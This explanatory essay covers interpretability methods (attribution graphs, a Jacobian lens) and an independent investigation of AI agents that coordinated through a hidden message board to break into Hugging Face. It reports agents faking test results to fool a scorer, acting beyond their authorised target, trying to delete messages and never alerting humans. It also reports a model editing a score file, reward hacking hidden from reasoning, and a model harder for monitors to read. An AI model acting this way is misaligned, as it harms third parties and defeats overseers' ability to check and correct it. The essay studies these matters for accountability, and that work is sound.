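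Researchers can also mislabel a feature. When they had only example texts to go on, the researchers thought the feature for a 6 and a 9 detected sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by looking at plots of all 10,000 sums. No such plot exists for a feature that responds to a kind of harmful request or a patient's symptoms, so a similar mistake could easily go unnoticed.

The graph may also leave out steps that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it doesn't show that features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other, which may be part of how the model works.

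The training penalty can encourage such shortcuts. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a faithful copy needs three active features. A single feature for A that writes all the later results directly incurs a smaller penalty and can give the same output. An explanation can therefore match the answer and get the steps wrong, which is a good reason to distrust a graph that nobody has tested. This does not refute the account of 36 + 59, because the researchers changed its intermediate features in Claude and the answer changed.

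Other researchers describe addition differently. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found a "bag of heuristics" in the neurons of language models, which fits the parallel paths well. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models encode numbers and described separate calculations of remainders that together determine the sum. Ameisen and colleagues consider the accounts largely compatible, but some of their important features, such as one for sums that start with 9, do not fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. They do not claim that their features are the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

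### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a different tool, which needs no replacement model. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

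where h is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last one. The derivative shows how a small change in h affects the end result. They average it over many token positions in 1,000 prompts, so that J reflects the model's general tendencies and not one context. Multiplying a state by J and then by the model's own output weights gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a readable list.

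When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order as the calculation moved through the layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the question or the answer. The list shows these intermediate results but not how the model added 4 and 17. An attribution graph can sometimes show how a model carries out a step like this.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the listed words affected the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

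In another set of tests, such swaps worked poorly for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside these patterns, or its working representation of a number does not align with the pattern for the word. Either would make it harder to trace arithmetic with this lens.

The patterns that the lens detects accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, and much routine processing takes place outside them. For example, a model has to keep track of line length when it continues a text with lines of fixed width. No numbers appeared on the list while it did so, and swapping number patterns did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

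This could help explain the model's false account of carrying the one. If its reports cannot draw on the routine it uses to add, it will answer questions about its method with a plausible explanation drawn from other information. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this to people inventing explanations for their own choices, but add that the evidence on models is still insufficient. Their essay with colleagues (2026) appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of commentaries that Anthropic invited.

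The lens has already given investigators useful leads about behaviour more important than addition. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. As the model typed the false values, the words listed by the lens included "manipulation". That single word could reflect an intention to deceive or only a classification of what was happening. Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect tool. It mainly covers concepts that fit into one token, and its lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

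### Can the inside be made comprehensible?

The addition example is the best argument for optimism about understanding language models. The model estimates the size of the sum, looks up the last digit and combines the two. A schoolchild could follow this method, and nobody put it into the model. Billions of multiplications can therefore have a shorter description, which people find only by studying the model. The researchers also correctly predicted some effects of their interventions, and they found that the model uses the same lookup feature for sums, tables and journal references. An improved transcoder or a way to trace attention would extend this kind of explanation to more prompts.

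Lindsey and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about how much such descriptions explain. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" even in simple contexts, and they think an accurate account of the model's mechanisms may require an overwhelmingly large graph. If so, better tools would show more of the calculation, but people would still have to leave most of it out to understand the rest. Features also split up as transcoders grow, which suggests the same problem.

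How much a trace's incompleteness matters depends on what someone wants to establish. Like a counterfactual explanation, a partial trace can show that a factor influenced an answer, but not that nothing else did. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a safety audit would likewise be only modest evidence that none exists, because the method could easily miss it.

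Most investigations also don't need a complete account. DeGrave's team used heat maps to find leads, then tested them by swapping markers between X-rays. Attribution graphs can provide leads for language models, and unlike heat maps they also suggest which internal step to change. At present they do this for only a minority of prompts and take hours of expert work, so they suit a few important cases better than the routine handling of complaints.

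### Who has the weights

All these methods require the model's weights. Researchers use the weights to calculate influences for an attribution graph and derivatives for the lens, and interventions change the model's internal activity while it runs. Claude's customers receive only its output. Anthropic has published interactive graphs that let readers check its interpretations, but it keeps the weights private, so outsiders can't trace Claude's answer to a prompt of their own.

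They can do so with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a platform for research on how models work internally, presents replications and extensions of the graph method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to a simpler task. The free program *circuit-tracer* builds graphs and changes features in any model that already has trained transcoders. Having the weights is not always enough, because transcoders are expensive to train.

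Anthropic also released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on one such model, and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example. These efforts show that people outside Anthropic can use the methods, but they do not confirm the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Only someone with that model's weights could repeat that analysis.

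To examine a disputed decision, a court or regulator would therefore need the weights of the exact model version that made it. Otherwise, it would have to let the developer run the analysis and trust the results, as the reporters in Amsterdam trusted the city's totals. Studying a similar open model would not be enough, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

Weights are also only part of what developers may disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University, rates companies on how much they publish about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, a year later. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were least open about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. Without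 the training data, people who download the weights may find the component that looks up 6 and 9, but they cannot establish which texts the model learned it from.

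## Reconstructing what AI agents did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Circuit tracing requires a model's weights and accounts for one token of output at a time. An AI agent, a language model that runs commands and works through a task in many steps, can produce millions of tokens before it finishes. Explaining why it acted as it did therefore depends mainly on records of the commands it ran, the messages it sent and the reasoning it wrote along the way, known as its chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators tried to explain the actions of about 1,200 agents in this way.

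OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit a particular weakness in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

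On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its employees and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident the same day.

### What the investigators received

OpenAI supplied all the evidence and set the terms. The investigators spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Both sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, which matches nearly all the records the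 investigators read.

| | What they received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Messages the agents left elsewhere, probably a small minority |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Parts lost when an agent's computer environment reset or a transcript broke off early |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents | The internal research model that ran the other 95 per cent, which OpenAI had locked away |
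| People and systems | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Related events | Some earlier activity from late June | Message boards in training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |

Whoever selects the records can also shape the result. The first 285 or so transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

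It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected simply because they contained the message board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written "well over 95%" of the messages. That is slightly too confident, because one miss in 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%.

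### Searching more text than anyone could read

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, which left about 63,000 separate messages. The transcripts were a larger problem because one person would have needed more than 30 years to read them full-time, even if each had been only a million tokens long, and many were longer.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model went through the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators checked what they could, but the write-ups alone came to over a thousand pages.

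The investigators also had to work out when things happened, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. Agents sometimes looked up the time, and the investigators used these readings to estimate the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, step 220 probably happened at about 10:10. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Such errors matter when trying to establish which of two agents had an idea first.

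The AI readers made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

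The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, although it had also taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied, but METR doubts that they would have noticed. METR also reports less confidence in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand. One investigator, in a post archived by The Code, claimed a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. That seems fair. The totals are more trustworthy than any single anecdote, because one misread transcript can make an anecdote wrong but barely changes a total.

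### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were preparing to deceive the program that would score their work, and their reasoning rarely mentioned deceiving people.

This problem goes beyond the gaps and overwritten files of the earlier cases because the system under investigation had tampered with the evidence. A cryptographic commitment of the kind Kroll and his colleagues proposed would reveal later changes to a log entry, but these entries were false from the start. The investigators could recognise the fakes because the transcripts also showed the agents setting them up. A more thorough forgery might have left no such traces, though the investigators would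 then have expected to find some partial attempts as well.

They were less sure about the message board. They saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the server by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July.

### Two accounts of the motive

An agent's motive here means the aim suggested by its reasoning, messages and commands. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI describes the agents as looking "to cheat by finding the solutions online".

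METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI reader listed every motive it found in each agent's transcript. It found that the agent wanted information about the scorer or access to it in 97 transcripts, and was interested in solutions or other agents' work in 89, so most agents had both aims. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that an agent might want another agent's transcript for clues about the scorer.

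The agents' situation supports METR's reading better than the labels do. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already worked out the secret text that counts as proof of success, so they had little use for an answer key. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained by other means. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. An investigator who knew only how the scorer worked would have found the attack hard to explain, because the explanation depends on a false belief recorded in the agents' reasoning.

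OpenAI's figures support the part about unsolvable tasks. There were 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the 898, that no model had ever solved, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators searched for agents that had thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone.

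### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Much of this evidence is text that the agents wrote about their own reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the one shows why that is a problem. Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a chain of thought without looking inside the model:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a note that claims to come from the answer key.
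3. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change. Repeating the question without the hint shows how often the answer changes by chance.
4. Look for the hint in the reasoning. If the model argues for C as though it had worked it out independently, the reasoning is unfaithful.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Across six kinds of hints, the average was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99 per cent of cases, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in under 2 per cent.

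Researchers can also alter a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a mistake in one step does not change the answer, the model probably did not use that step. How much the models relied on their written reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of them.

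*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, which are artificial. For example, a model can be asked whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped. If it answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument cannot be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which such models were substantially more faithful, but that study used only one kind of hint, which appeals to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

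These experiments mostly reveal omissions. They give good reason to doubt an investigator who concludes that an agent had no other motive because it mentioned none, but less reason to doubt an agent that writes openly about cheating and then runs the commands to do it. METR's finding that agents wanted to know about the scorer is therefore better supported than its finding that they rarely thought about deceiving humans, because the second finding depends on what the AI readers did not find.

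### Tasks too hard to do without writing

The usual defence of written reasoning is that hint experiments make it look worse than it is. A model can use the hint "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but if a task requires more steps than the model can carry out internally, it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can then find. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR made this argument in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a reply to the Anthropic study.

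Suppose the hint is a long calculation whose result gives the right option. If a model can do the calculation only by writing it out, its reasoning will show when it used the hint. Chen and colleagues found lower faithfulness on the harder of their two sets of questions. This does not contradict the argument, because the hints were equally easy to use in both sets and the result does not show what happens when a hint is hard to use.

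The attack on Hugging Face took hundreds of agents several days, and they could hardly have kept track of plans, failures and one another's messages without writing much of this down. But a brief decision within the attack, such as whether to report an exposed password, doesn't need long reasoning and might leave no trace in the text.

### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

Researchers also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misconduct from the reasoning. Accurate reasoning can still omit a fact that the reader needs to detect misconduct.

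OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than previous models. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces passages saying that the company ran some tests without interfering and others in which it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor. The decrease means that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

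OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them, that there was no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. These points are reassuring about how often Astra misbehaves, but they don't help someone investigating an incident after it happens, because the record of the model's reasons would contain less.

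Forkast reports that another measure, controllability, rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra, and presents this as an improvement. If controllability means that a model can shape its reasoning text on instruction, the rise is a drawback for investigators, because such a model could also leave things out of it.

The change may be partly due to the model's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more work before it writes the next token, so fewer tasks would be too hard to do without writing, which weakens the argument from hard tasks. The safety experts whom Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former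 OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

### Who may read the reasoning

Developers commonly show users a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the original text. When OpenAI introduced this practice with its o1 model in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the text useful for monitoring. Competitors could train their own models on the original text. If customers could read it, OpenAI would also be under pressure to train the model to reason politely, which might teach the model to conceal what monitors need to see.

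The last reason is the best one, but it justifies hiding the text from the public, not from a court or an investigator. A user whose agent has deleted her files has a stronger claim to see it than a curious customer does. A summary gives her one model's account of another model's account, and she cannot check what it omits. The AI reader failed to make a deceptive code change clear, which shows how much can be lost even when nobody intends to mislead. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than what users see.

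The Hugging Face investigation shows that a middle course is possible. The investigators had access to the agents' raw reasoning, although they and their AI readers could examine only parts of it closely. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish no more than 30 direct excerpts, so they paraphrased some others. This resembles the European court's procedure for trade secrets, in which a judge or authority sees the material and decides how much to pass on, except that here the company decided.

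OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls during editing, although it stands by the findings. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and said legislators should consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies did not grant it voluntarily.

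OpenAI widened the evidence considerably when the investigators asked. Without the two additional visits, the investigators would have seen less than a third of the agents' activity and missed the faked results. A company can also argue that negotiating full access would have taken longer. But the visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and an agency with legal powers would not have needed permission.

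In its August report, OpenAI plans to extend automated monitoring of reasoning to training and testing, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying discovery. The company says the new system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The plan strengthens internal responses to incidents but does not commit OpenAI to giving outside investigators access after the next one.

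Outsiders cannot check the most important part of OpenAI's explanation, which traces the agents' conduct to training. OpenAI says some agents had earned rewards in training for cheating and for using tools in unintended ways, and that such behaviour increased during training runs behind the research model. The three investigators could not examine those runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish in future whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months; its team had six days at OpenAI.
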